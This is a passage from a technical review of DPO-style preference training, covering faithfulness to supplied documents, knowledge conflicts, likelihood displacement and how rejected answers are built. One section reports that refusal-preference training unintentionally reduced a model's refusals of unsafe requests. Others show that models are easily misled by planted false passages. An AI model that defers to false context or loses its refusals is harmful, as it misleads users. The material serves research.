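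They trained four open models with DPO and compared them with models fine-tuned on the faithful answers alone. They also tried a prompt that needs no training. It presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". These are the percentages of single-step questions on which each model followed the altered passage:

| Model | Untrained | "Bob" prompt | SFT | DPO |
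|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

DPO did best on all four. It also cut how often Llama-2-7B answered from memory, from 25.6% to 3.3%. But the prompt gave that model about half of the same improvement without any training, and DPO beat the prompt by only 2 points on the longer questions. With Qwen2-7B, DPO's lead on longer questions was much larger, at 18 to 24 points.

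Bi and colleagues conclude that imitation can't teach this skill, but their fine-tuning barely changed any of the four models, and KnowPO's fine-tuning achieved much more.

The paper doesn't describe holding back any ConFiQA questions for the test, so its results on other data are important. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-2-7B went from 50.8% to 88.9% in a test that used passages edited to support a false answer. The model's tendency to follow an altered passage therefore carries over to new questions. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively in ordinary search-based systems, where most passages are true.

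Bi and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to check whether the training damaged the models' factual knowledge. Accuracy on its single-answer questions fell from 32.9% to 31.7% for Llama-2-7B and from 54.7% to 52.7% for Mistral-7B, and rose by less than a point for the other two models. They take these small changes as evidence that a model can become more faithful without becoming less factual. But the test supplies no documents, so it shows only that the models still recall facts when nothing contradicts them. It doesn't measure how they respond when a document is wrong.

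### Two kinds of error in KnowPO

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to follow a document that answers the question and to use what it learned in training when no document does. They built their data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people marked whether a passage answers a question.

They first ask the model each question without documents to find out what it remembers. They then choose an answer that conflicts with the model's. If the model was wrong, they can use the correct answer. Otherwise, GPT-4 writes a plausible false answer, which replaces the true one in the passage. Every prompt contains four documents. In a conflicting set, one document gives the conflicting answer, another covers the same topic without answering the question, and two cover other topics. In an irrelevant set, none of the four answers the question, although two are on a related topic.

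This gives three kinds of preference pair:

| Documents | Chosen | Rejected | How the rejected answer is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about Harris's nomination | Harris | Biden | The model answers without documents |
| Story about Harris's nomination | Harris | Mark Kelly, a possible running mate in the story | GPT-4 picks a wrong answer from the documents |
| Article about 1968 | Biden | Humphrey | GPT-4 picks a wrong answer from the documents |

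GPT-4 is instructed to supply a word that appears in the documents, differs from the intended answer and could reasonably answer the question. Kelly is a good choice because a hasty reader might well confuse a running mate with a nominee.

The chosen answer in the last row is out of date. Zhang and colleagues reward the model for answering from memory, whether or not its memory is right. This is less of a problem because the full answer states that the supplied documents don't answer the question and that the answer comes from the model's own knowledge, so a reader can decide whether to check it.

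Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models from 2023, Baichuan2-7B and Llama-2-13B, on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. They measured how often each model followed a document that conflicted with its memory, and how often it kept its own answer when the documents were irrelevant. These are the percentages on held-out SQuAD questions:

| Training | Baichuan2-7B follows | Baichuan2-7B keeps | Llama-2-13B follows | Llama-2-13B keeps |
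|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.51 | 9.80 | 52.71 | 11.95 |
| SFT only | 71.09 | 36.50 | 75.96 | 42.87 |
| DPO only | 69.39 | 37.50 | 74.73 | 42.86 |
| SFT, then DPO | 80.64 | 38.77 | 76.11 | 44.64 |
| SFT, then DPO, lengths not matched | 54.45 | 43.45 | 61.36 | 50.30 |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Adding DPO helped Baichuan2-7B follow conflicting documents in another 9.6% of cases but made almost no difference to Llama-2-13B on these questions, though Llama-2-13B gained 3.5 and 6.8 points on two other sets of conflicts. On Chinese medical questions, which neither model saw in training, fine-tuning raised Baichuan2-7B from 58.7% to 95.7%, and DPO added only half a point.

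Even the best models kept their own answer less than half the time when given irrelevant documents, so overinclusion, or at least some disturbance from them, remained common.

Training on thousands of invented facts could also have caused the models to memorise them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking the questions again without documents. Only 4.7% of Baichuan2-7B's answers and 4.3% of Llama-2-13B's matched the invented ones, about one percentage point more than after fine-tuning alone. The models evidently learned to follow the documents without memorising their contents.

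### What length and the ratio of errors did

The last row of the table shows how badly preference training can go wrong. In the first version of the data, answers from memory tended to be long and well formatted, while answers from conflicting documents were short. DPO therefore trained the models to give longer answers, which were usually the ones from memory.

Baichuan2-7B then followed conflicting documents in 54.45% of cases, 26 points below the version with matched lengths and 17 points below fine-tuning alone. This preference training therefore undid more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. The model did get better at keeping its own answer when the documents were irrelevant, from 38.77% to 43.45%, because answers from memory score well on that test. A developer who tested only with irrelevant documents would have concluded that the mismatch helped.

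Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting every answer, chosen or rejected, to follow a few standard wordings of about the same length. This changed the format as well as the length, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage came from length alone. But the same pattern appears in both models and on all three general test sets, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

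Zhang and colleagues also varied the balance between ignorance pairs, which teach a model to use a conflicting document, and overinclusion pairs, which teach it to disregard irrelevant documents. They tried seven ratios of ignorance to overinclusion pairs, from 1:5 to 5:1, all on Baichuan2-7B. As the share of ignorance pairs rose, the model followed conflicting documents more often, but irrelevant documents also misled it more often. Above 1:1, the gains on conflicting documents slowed and the losses on irrelevant ones grew steeper. Below 1:1, the opposite was true, so they chose 1:1.

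That is a sensible default, but it comes from one model and one question set. The best ratio for a real system presumably depends on how often its search returns something useful. A system whose search nearly always finds the right page can safely use more ignorance pairs than one whose search often misses it.

A later result suggests that an even ratio isn't enough if the two kinds of example differ in some other way. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether Llama-3.1-8B answers when the supplied text contains enough information and declines when it doesn't. In one training set, the single-step questions came with sufficient text and the multi-step questions with insufficient text. The trained model answered none of the answerable multi-step questions correctly and correctly declined only 16.8% of the unanswerable single-step ones. It had learned to decide by the type of question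 instead of checking the text. When the training data contained matched pairs of sufficient and insufficient text, the model was right on 76% to 86% of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions.

KnowPO has some protection against this shortcut because all its questions come from one source. Context-DPO has less variety because its passages always contain a falsehood, so the model never trains on an ordinary passage that agrees with its memory.

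### When the document is false

The main objection to this training is that it assumes the documents deserve more trust than the model. When they don't, a model trained this way may repeat a document's false claim that it would previously have questioned. For example, Bi and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a passage that attributes *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura. Before training, the model answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, "not Hikaru Nakamura". After training, it named Nakamura without any warning. Bi and colleagues count this as an improvement, but someone whose search had turned up a mistaken or malicious web page would be better off with the first answer.

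Defenders can reply that many tasks demand faithfulness to the document. A lawyer who asks about a contract's late-payment terms wants the terms in that contract, not typical ones. A company may have changed a policy since the model's training ended. In such cases the model's memory is less reliable than the document. A model that silently overrides a document also makes the document's errors harder to find.

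*FIDES* (2026) defends using false passages as a test because they separate two possible causes of a wrong answer, a search that found poor evidence and a model that didn't follow good evidence. If the passage is fixed and contradicts the model's memory, only the model's handling of it can explain the result. This justifies using such passages for measurement, but it doesn't show that a model should learn to obey every passage it sees in use.

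Whether a model should follow a false passage also depends on what the user asked for. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains models with a prompt that tells them to answer only from the context, even if it seems wrong. A model that follows a false passage under this instruction is doing what the user asked. The Context-DPO training prompts contain only the passage and the question, so the model learns to defer to a passage without being told to. Bi and colleagues didn't try training the model to defer only when instructed, which would answer much of the objection.

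Another reply is that the training set can include irrelevant documents, as KnowPO's does, so that the model learns not to trust everything. This helps against overinclusion, but it teaches the model to judge only whether a passage answers the question, not whether the passage is true. When GPT-4 has inserted a falsehood into a relevant passage, the chosen answer repeats the falsehood.

### How newer models handle conflicts

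In 2024, the strongest models were often the least likely to follow a supplied passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed the altered passage on only 12.1% of single-step questions, compared with 61.5% for the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Researchers still build training data to counter this, and *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same name-swapping technique. But the evidence from 2026 suggests that whether a model follows the passage now depends heavily on the task.

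Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine open models turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were fictional, and some had names or dates swapped to make them false. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the models scored only 0.05 lower on the false lists than on the true ones, on a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the difference was 0.18, but its scores agreed with human ratings much less well than Kimi K3's, so relying on it could have overstated the effect of false input several times over.

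The facts concern Czech and Slovak local matters, and the smaller models barely distinguished true lists from false ones, so they had little firm knowledge that could lead them to override the supplied data. The largest models had learned more of the facts, yet they scored nearly the same on lists they had classed as false (4.92) as on those they had classed as true (4.94). Lapses still occurred, as when the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year.

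The difference from GPT-4o's 12.1% may be due as much to the type of request as to progress since 2024. An instruction to put a list into a sentence is clearly about the list, but "What continent is Kyiv located in?" sounds like a question about the world, even with a passage above it.

Unrelated training can make a model go back to favoring its own answer over the one in a supplied document. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied refusals) examines on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger one guides it at each token. The questions were about particular scientific papers, so the correct answer was whatever the paper said. The researchers edited one key fact in each paper, and anything that depended on it, so that a different answer became correct.

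Distillation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown only this improvement, but distillation also lowered accuracy on the edited papers from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the model had answered correctly with the original paper, it kept the old answer after the edit 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before distillation. This share rose by about 20 points for answers that the model already strongly favoured before seeing any document, and by 5 points for those it favoured least.

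Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by training on both versions of each paper. The loss includes a margin that favours the original answer when the model is given the original paper, and the new answer when it is given the edited one. Each answer is therefore preferred with one version and rejected with the other, so the model has to use the paper to choose between them. After this training, Qwen3-4B kept the original answer on 25.9% of the questions, which is still worse than the 20.1% before distillation. Its accuracy on the original papers was 51.9%, which preserves most of the gain from distillation.

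### Models that trust too much

Other recent work finds that false information in the prompt misleads models too easily. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 questions that can be answered without documents. They posed each question alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The hints took forms such as a search result, a lecture note or an answer key. Misleading hints lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. They also lowered accuracy for leading models of mid-2026, from 96.0% to 86.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 96.0% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

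*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from a credible-looking outside source than when it was the user's own belief. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were better at learning from examples in the prompt but worse at resisting examples that taught a false rule. Bi and colleagues saw roughly the opposite trend, although worked examples are a different kind of evidence from a passage.

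These results strengthen the objection. A model that already believes a fake answer key doesn't need further training to defer to whatever it reads. But training it to distrust documents has its own cost, which Sun and colleagues measured. They used questions that a model answered correctly on its own and wrongly after a misleading hint. The correct response became the chosen answer, and the response that followed the hint became the rejected one. One version of the training used only prompts with misleading hints. The other divided the same pairs equally among the four kinds of prompt. (The balanced method is called SCOPE, but it is unrelated to the SCOPE of Duong and colleagues.) The figures are accuracy percentages:

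| Model and training | Question alone | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| DPO, balanced | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| DPO, balanced | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

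After training only on misleading hints, Llama-3.2-3B did worse with a correct hint than with no hint, because it had learned to avoid whatever a hint suggested. Balanced training gave it the same resistance to misleading hints without this damage. One-sided training harmed Qwen3-4B much less. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Under misleading hints, a simple warning in the prompt produced 80.2% resistance for Qwen3-4B and 62.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, nearly as much as either kind of training. The advantage of balanced training is mostly that it keeps the other three scores up.

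Balanced training also leaves out the case that matters most for search systems, where the model doesn't already know the answer. The model can answer every training question from memory, whatever the prompt contains. The pairs can therefore teach it not to abandon what it knows, but not to learn something new from a document, which is the usual reason for supplying one.

A model cannot simply follow the supplied documents when they contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models sets of evidence in which some pieces were misinformation. GPT-5 reached the correct conclusion in 61.5% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote some of the misleading evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest accuracy of the seven models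 but the highest faithfulness score, with 89.9% of its claims supported by something in the evidence, though often by the wrong document. Neither Context-DPO nor KnowPO covers this situation, because each of their prompts contains at most one document that answers the question.

### Alternatives to rejecting memory

Preference pairs can also reward a model for working out which source to believe. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) trained a model on preferences between lines of reasoning about its own confidence and the supplied text, which was sometimes wrong. The trained model resisted 72.2% of false documents written in the style of Wikipedia with invented citations. *RPO* (2025) compares a model's answers with and without retrieved documents and prefers the correct one. Such methods need the true answer to every training question, whereas Context-DPO needs only a passage and an edit.

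An older approach keeps the remembered answer instead of rejecting it. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory. In one training example, an edited passage names Brazil as the country that borders both Belarus and Romania. The model should answer Brazil from the passage and Ukraine from memory. If the passage is empty or irrelevant, the first answer should be "unanswerable".

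The training mixture had a large effect here too. A model trained with empty and irrelevant passages, but no altered ones, recognised only 35.6% of irrelevant passages as useless. Adding altered passages raised this to 99.5%, perhaps because the model could no longer do well by giving its remembered answer in both places. On altered passages, the full model correctly gave the passage's answer 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

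When the model gives one answer from memory and another from the document, the user can see any conflict and look into it, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether to trust the model or the document more. The model doesn't always keep the two sources separate. When asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, it gave Scott Disick as its answer from memory when the passage was true and Kanye West when the passage was false. An answer from memory alone would not have changed with the passage.

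## How flawed the rejected answer should be

A constructed rejected answer can be wrong by one word or wrong throughout. Bi and colleagues' sentences about Kyiv differ only in the continent they name, while LongFaith's knowledge-conflict chains contain invented places and broken logic. The degree of error affects how much the model learns and whether training damages it. The explanation starts with the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each change to the model's weights.

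### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one pair, call $z = \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]$ the margin, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model never changes, so its terms in $\rho$ are constants and vanish on differentiation. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma(-z) \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

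Each training step moves the weights slightly against this gradient, pushing the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales both pushes. It starts at 0.5, shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, and rises towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the model degenerate.

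An answer's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens. If both answers open with the same words, the model predicts those words from the same preceding text, so their terms are equal and cancel. With $k$ as the first position where the answers differ, the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t \ge k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}).$$

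The main argument for small edits is that they concentrate the training signal on the error. Both Kyiv sentences begin "Kyiv is located in the continent of", so the whole signal comes from the name of the continent.

The argument weakens when the answers continue after the edit. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that identical words after the first difference need not cancel, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. They trained models to turn text into structured records, where a wrong label may sit among many brackets and field names. Only 20% of the tokens in one dataset and 13% in the other encoded a scored decision. DPO can devote much of its update to the other tokens.

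### When the loss falls and the chosen answer falls too

Here is an example with $\beta = 0.1$ in which both answers become less likely:

| Answer | Log-likelihood before | Log-likelihood after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −60 | −15 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 15) = 1.3$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(1.3) = 0.241$, even though the chosen answer is now $e^2$, or about seven, times less likely than before.

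The harm depends on where the drop occurs. If the drop is spread evenly over 40 tokens, it lowers the typical token's probability from 37% to 35%, which a reader might never notice. If it all falls on one name that the model used to get right 90% of the time, accuracy on that name falls to about 12%.

### Why similar answers fall together

Any change to the weights that lowers one answer also affects others like it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. After one small step, the answers change by approximately

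$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) &\approx C \, \big( \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \big),\\
\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) &\approx C \, \big( g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2 \big),
\end{aligned}$$

where $C$ is a small positive number. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change in weights would raise both answers. Suppose that $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$. The chosen answer then changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$, so the margin grows although both have fallen. With the two norms swapped, both would rise. Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected gradient to be the larger one, which makes a joint fall the more common outcome.

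They also worked out, in a simplified model, how training changes the probabilities of two answers that differ by one token in the middle. In the chosen answer, tokens before the edit keep the same probability, the token at the edit becomes more likely, and tokens after it become less likely. The last result assumes that the shared ending is easier to predict after the right word than after the wrong one. The gradient is stronger for less expected words, so training pushes the rejected answer's ending down more strongly than it pushes the chosen answer's ending up. Because the two contexts are nearly the same, the chosen ending also becomes less likely, and a longer shared ending loses more probability.

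A small experiment by Yuan and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to label tweets as positive or negative. Training made the chosen answer more likely when it was a single word. It made the chosen answer less likely when the label was followed by "sentiment", and reduced its likelihood further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". A developer could therefore try to place the flaw near the end of an answer, or cut both answers off soon after the flaw.

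### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the problem where the loss falls but the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers falls too. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen ones, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

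In one experiment, three small models were trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and training on this pair moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning. The resulting vector can point towards words that have little to do with "No", or that mean the opposite.

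This result seems to contradict a proof by Yuan and colleagues that the chosen answer's probability rises when the answers are single tokens. But their proof holds the model's internal states fixed and trains only the last layer, whereas full training changes both. Their tweet labels were also opposites rather than near-synonyms.

The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe request in a set, then trained the model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. These pairs came from ordinary sampling, so the risk applies to sampled pairs as well as constructed ones.

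In factual training, a pair that prefers 1698 to 1903 could similarly lower the probability of both dates and raise that of a third. The drop in accuracy under DPO alone in *PretrainRL* may be an example. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier researchers saw DPO harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and displaced probability is likely to land on a wrong one. Open conversation allows many good answers, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement there may often be harmless.

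### Measuring similarity

Razin and colleagues also looked for a way to spot the dangerous pairs before training. Their CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) uses the vectors that the model computes as it reads each answer. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of those vectors over the two answers,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A pair of identical answers scores 0. The score is usually below 0 when the rejected answer produces different internal states in the model, but it can be above 0 when the rejected answer is much longer. The researchers trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the likelihood of the chosen answers always fell more in groups with higher scores.

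Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the loss. This weakens the case for simply avoiding small edits. However, UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so even its closest pairs may differ by much more than one deliberate change. The result shows that wording is a poor guide to similarity in general, but it doesn't settle how risky a one-word edit is.

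### Remedies

One remedy is to drop the risky pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, training raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Discarding 85% of a dataset is a large loss, though perhaps less so for a developer who can generate more.

Adding an imitation term for the chosen answer is simpler than filtering. It also prevented the fall in refusals, though it raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely stopped the decline in the probability of chosen answers, but it includes no run without the term for comparison. ORPO has an imitation term built in, but Razin and colleagues left the question of whether it suffers from displacement to later work.

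Fodeh and colleagues use rejected records that are valid in form and mostly correct, with one wrong label or link, or a missing or extra record. They add an imitation term to DPO that acts only on tokens in the chosen answer to which the model gives a probability below 0.87. DPO has no direct effect on an opening that both answers share, because the shared tokens cancel out in its loss. The imitation term can still train the model on the low-probability tokens there.

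They tested six Llama and Qwen models on labelling messages between patients and doctors. Compared with fine-tuning, plain DPO changed the main score by −5.1 to +3.4 points, while DPO with the added term raised it by 1.3 to 6.6. With the cut-off lowered to 0.25, the term rarely acts, so the score should be close to that of plain DPO, but Llama-3.2-3B scored 61.6, compared with 74.8 for plain DPO. Other training settings may therefore account for part of the difference between the methods.

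Another option is to change the preference loss itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss is compatible with a goal that penalises drift only on answers in the training data. If some answer outside the data would earn at least as high a reward, the best solution to that goal leaves every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, with at most 37% of its original probability.

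Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the constant $\beta$ with $\beta$ divided by $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an answer counts for more as it becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen answer unchanged, DPO reaches a margin of 1.3 when the rejected answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 13. SquaredPO reaches the same margin after a fall of about 1.9, so there is much less pressure to lower the likelihood further. The researchers report less displacement on summaries of Reddit posts and performance competitive with DPO.

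Claims for new losses deserve some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of tests. Papers also use "displacement" loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), which trains models that read images, DPO lowers the chosen answer's reward to about +2 and the rejected one's to −25. If reward means $\beta \rho$, as it usually does, it starts at 0, so the chosen answer has fallen from an earlier peak but is still more likely than before training. That wouldn't count as displacement under Razin and colleagues' definition.

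### Keeping the difficult pairs

Developers often remove pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. *Learning More from Less* (2026), for example, builds training pairs by altering charts, then discards the pairs with the subtlest changes.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, kept such pairs but used them differently. They first confirmed that DPO on Llama-3-8B worked worse with UltraFeedback pairs whose quality ratings were close. They then applied DPO to the other pairs, from the widest rating gap to the narrowest, and finished by imitating the chosen answers from the close pairs. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a set of general requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

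| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Imitation for rating gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Imitation for rating gaps below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Imitation for rating gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The method depends heavily on the cut-off, and even at the best setting it scored 16.6% on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO. The results also carry over poorly to constructed negatives. Two sampled answers with similar ratings may be alike only in quality, and the label may be wrong. A constructed pair can differ by one word and still have an obvious winner, for example when one summary names the wrong drug.

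### How SCOPE controls the number of errors

SCOPE, the method that Duong and colleagues use for summarising articles and describing tables, works as follows:

1. Split the training examples in half and fine-tune a model on the first half.
2. For each input in the second half, generate a rejected answer one token at a time. With probability $1 - \alpha$, the next token comes from the fine-tuned model, which sees the input. With probability $\alpha$, it comes from the original pretrained model, which sees only the answer so far.
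3. Use the human-written answer as the chosen side and train the fine-tuned model with DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$.

In symbols, each token of the rejected answer for input $c$ comes from the mixture

$$y_t \sim (1 - \alpha) \, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, c) + \alpha \, p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the pretrained one. Both models continue the same text. A wrong name from the pretrained model therefore stays in the answer, and the fine-tuned model has to write around it. This imitates a common way in which models hallucinate, when a familiar phrase from training displaces what the document contains.

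Duong and colleagues show the effect with a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874:

| $\alpha$ | What the rejected answer contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | The correct number and year |
| 0.1 | An added claim that he was the first governor elected by popular vote |
| 0.3 | The wrong middle initial, and election in 1854 |
| 0.5 | The 7th governor, from 1974, and a former congressman |
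| 0.8 | A discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer |

With $\alpha = 0$ the rejected sentence is faithful to the table, so the pair penalises a good answer.

### Three ranges of alpha

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B at different values of $\alpha$ and tracked the likelihood of the chosen and rejected answers. When $\alpha$ was low, both likelihoods fell together. The model began to repeat itself, and its scores for faithfulness and for overlap with human-written descriptions dropped. When $\alpha$ was high, the rejected answers quickly became very unlikely, and the model ended up about as faithful as after ordinary fine-tuning. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. At 0.5, the chosen answers kept their likelihood while the rejected ones became less likely more gradually.

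The failure at low $\alpha$ looks like displacement, but it could occur even if the two answers shared few words. The chosen answer is a sentence written by a person, and the rejected one is close to what the fine-tuned model would write anyway, much of which is fluent and correct. Lowering the probability of that text makes the model less likely to write as it normally does, which could cause repetition. Duong and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of similarity between the two answers.

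### What SCOPE gained and lost

On XSum's BBC articles, SCOPE made Llama-2-7B's summaries more faithful and less like the human ones. AlignScore estimates how well the article supports a summary, and ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the human-written summary. Duong and colleagues also adapted Cao and Wang's CLIFF to the same model:

| Training of Llama-2-7B | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
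| Fine-tuning on all examples | 56.25 | 34.92 |
| CLIFF | 57.46 | 35.58 |
| SCOPE | 65.10 | 27.58 |

Duong and colleagues argue that overlap is a poor measure of summaries, and that the drop reflects a move away from habits learned in fine-tuning. But when they read the output, they also found that SCOPE tends to quote parts of the article directly, which suggests another cause. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, but a summary made of quotations is less useful. On PubMed abstracts, however, AlignScore rose from 46.89 to 58.17 while ROUGE-L fell only from 24.58 to 24.00, so the gain doesn't always come with a large drop in overlap.

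The results depend on the strength of training as well as on the rejected answers. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, lowered AlignScore on the XSum validation set from 65.37 to 59.30 and raised ROUGE-L from 30.66 to 33.80. A developer can therefore raise $\beta$ to get summaries closer to the human ones, with some loss of faithfulness, without changing $\alpha$.

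AlignScore also misses some errors. One article reports that a Danish footballer, identified only by his surname, Fischer, is joining Middlesbrough. The fine-tuned model wrote that the club had signed Nicklas Bendtner, a different player, and scored 0.4 out of 100. SCOPE wrote "Nicky Fischer" and scored 82.65, though the player's name is Viktor Fischer.

Five annotators compared the two models' descriptions of Wikipedia tables, not their XSum summaries, and judged 25 pairs each. They found SCOPE's description more faithful in 50 of the 125 judgments (40.0%) and the fine-tuned model's in 19 (15.2%), with the rest tied. That gap is too wide to put down to chance. But a tie could mean that both descriptions contained errors. The annotators also judged only faithfulness, so their judgments don't show whether SCOPE's descriptions were better to read. On XSum, GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's summaries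 for faithfulness by 61.0% to 36.3%.

The benefit was much smaller for a general-purpose model. When Duong and colleagues started from instruction data instead of examples of one task, AlignScore on XSum rose only from 84.70 to 86.59. That model was already far more faithful than the specialised ones, so it had less room to improve.

### Answers the model would hardly ever give

A sentence about an astronomer makes a poor rejected answer to a question about a governor, because training only makes an answer the model would never have written even less likely. DPO measures each answer against its own starting likelihood, so the pair's gradient is at first scaled by 0.5, the same factor as for any other pair. If the sentence's log-likelihood then drops from −150 to −180 while the chosen answer's stays the same, the margin is 3 with $\beta = 0.1$. The factor has then shrunk to 0.05, and the pair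 has almost no further influence on training.

The model also doesn't need to read the table closely to lower the probability of such an answer, because the answer changes the subject. If the rejected sentence instead has the right governor and the wrong year, the model has to use the date in the table to lower that sentence's probability without lowering the correct sentence's.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If chosen and rejected answers come from nearly the same distribution, DPO has nothing to learn from. Once they differ enough, making the rejected answers worse adds little, and the quality of the chosen answers limits how well the trained model can perform.

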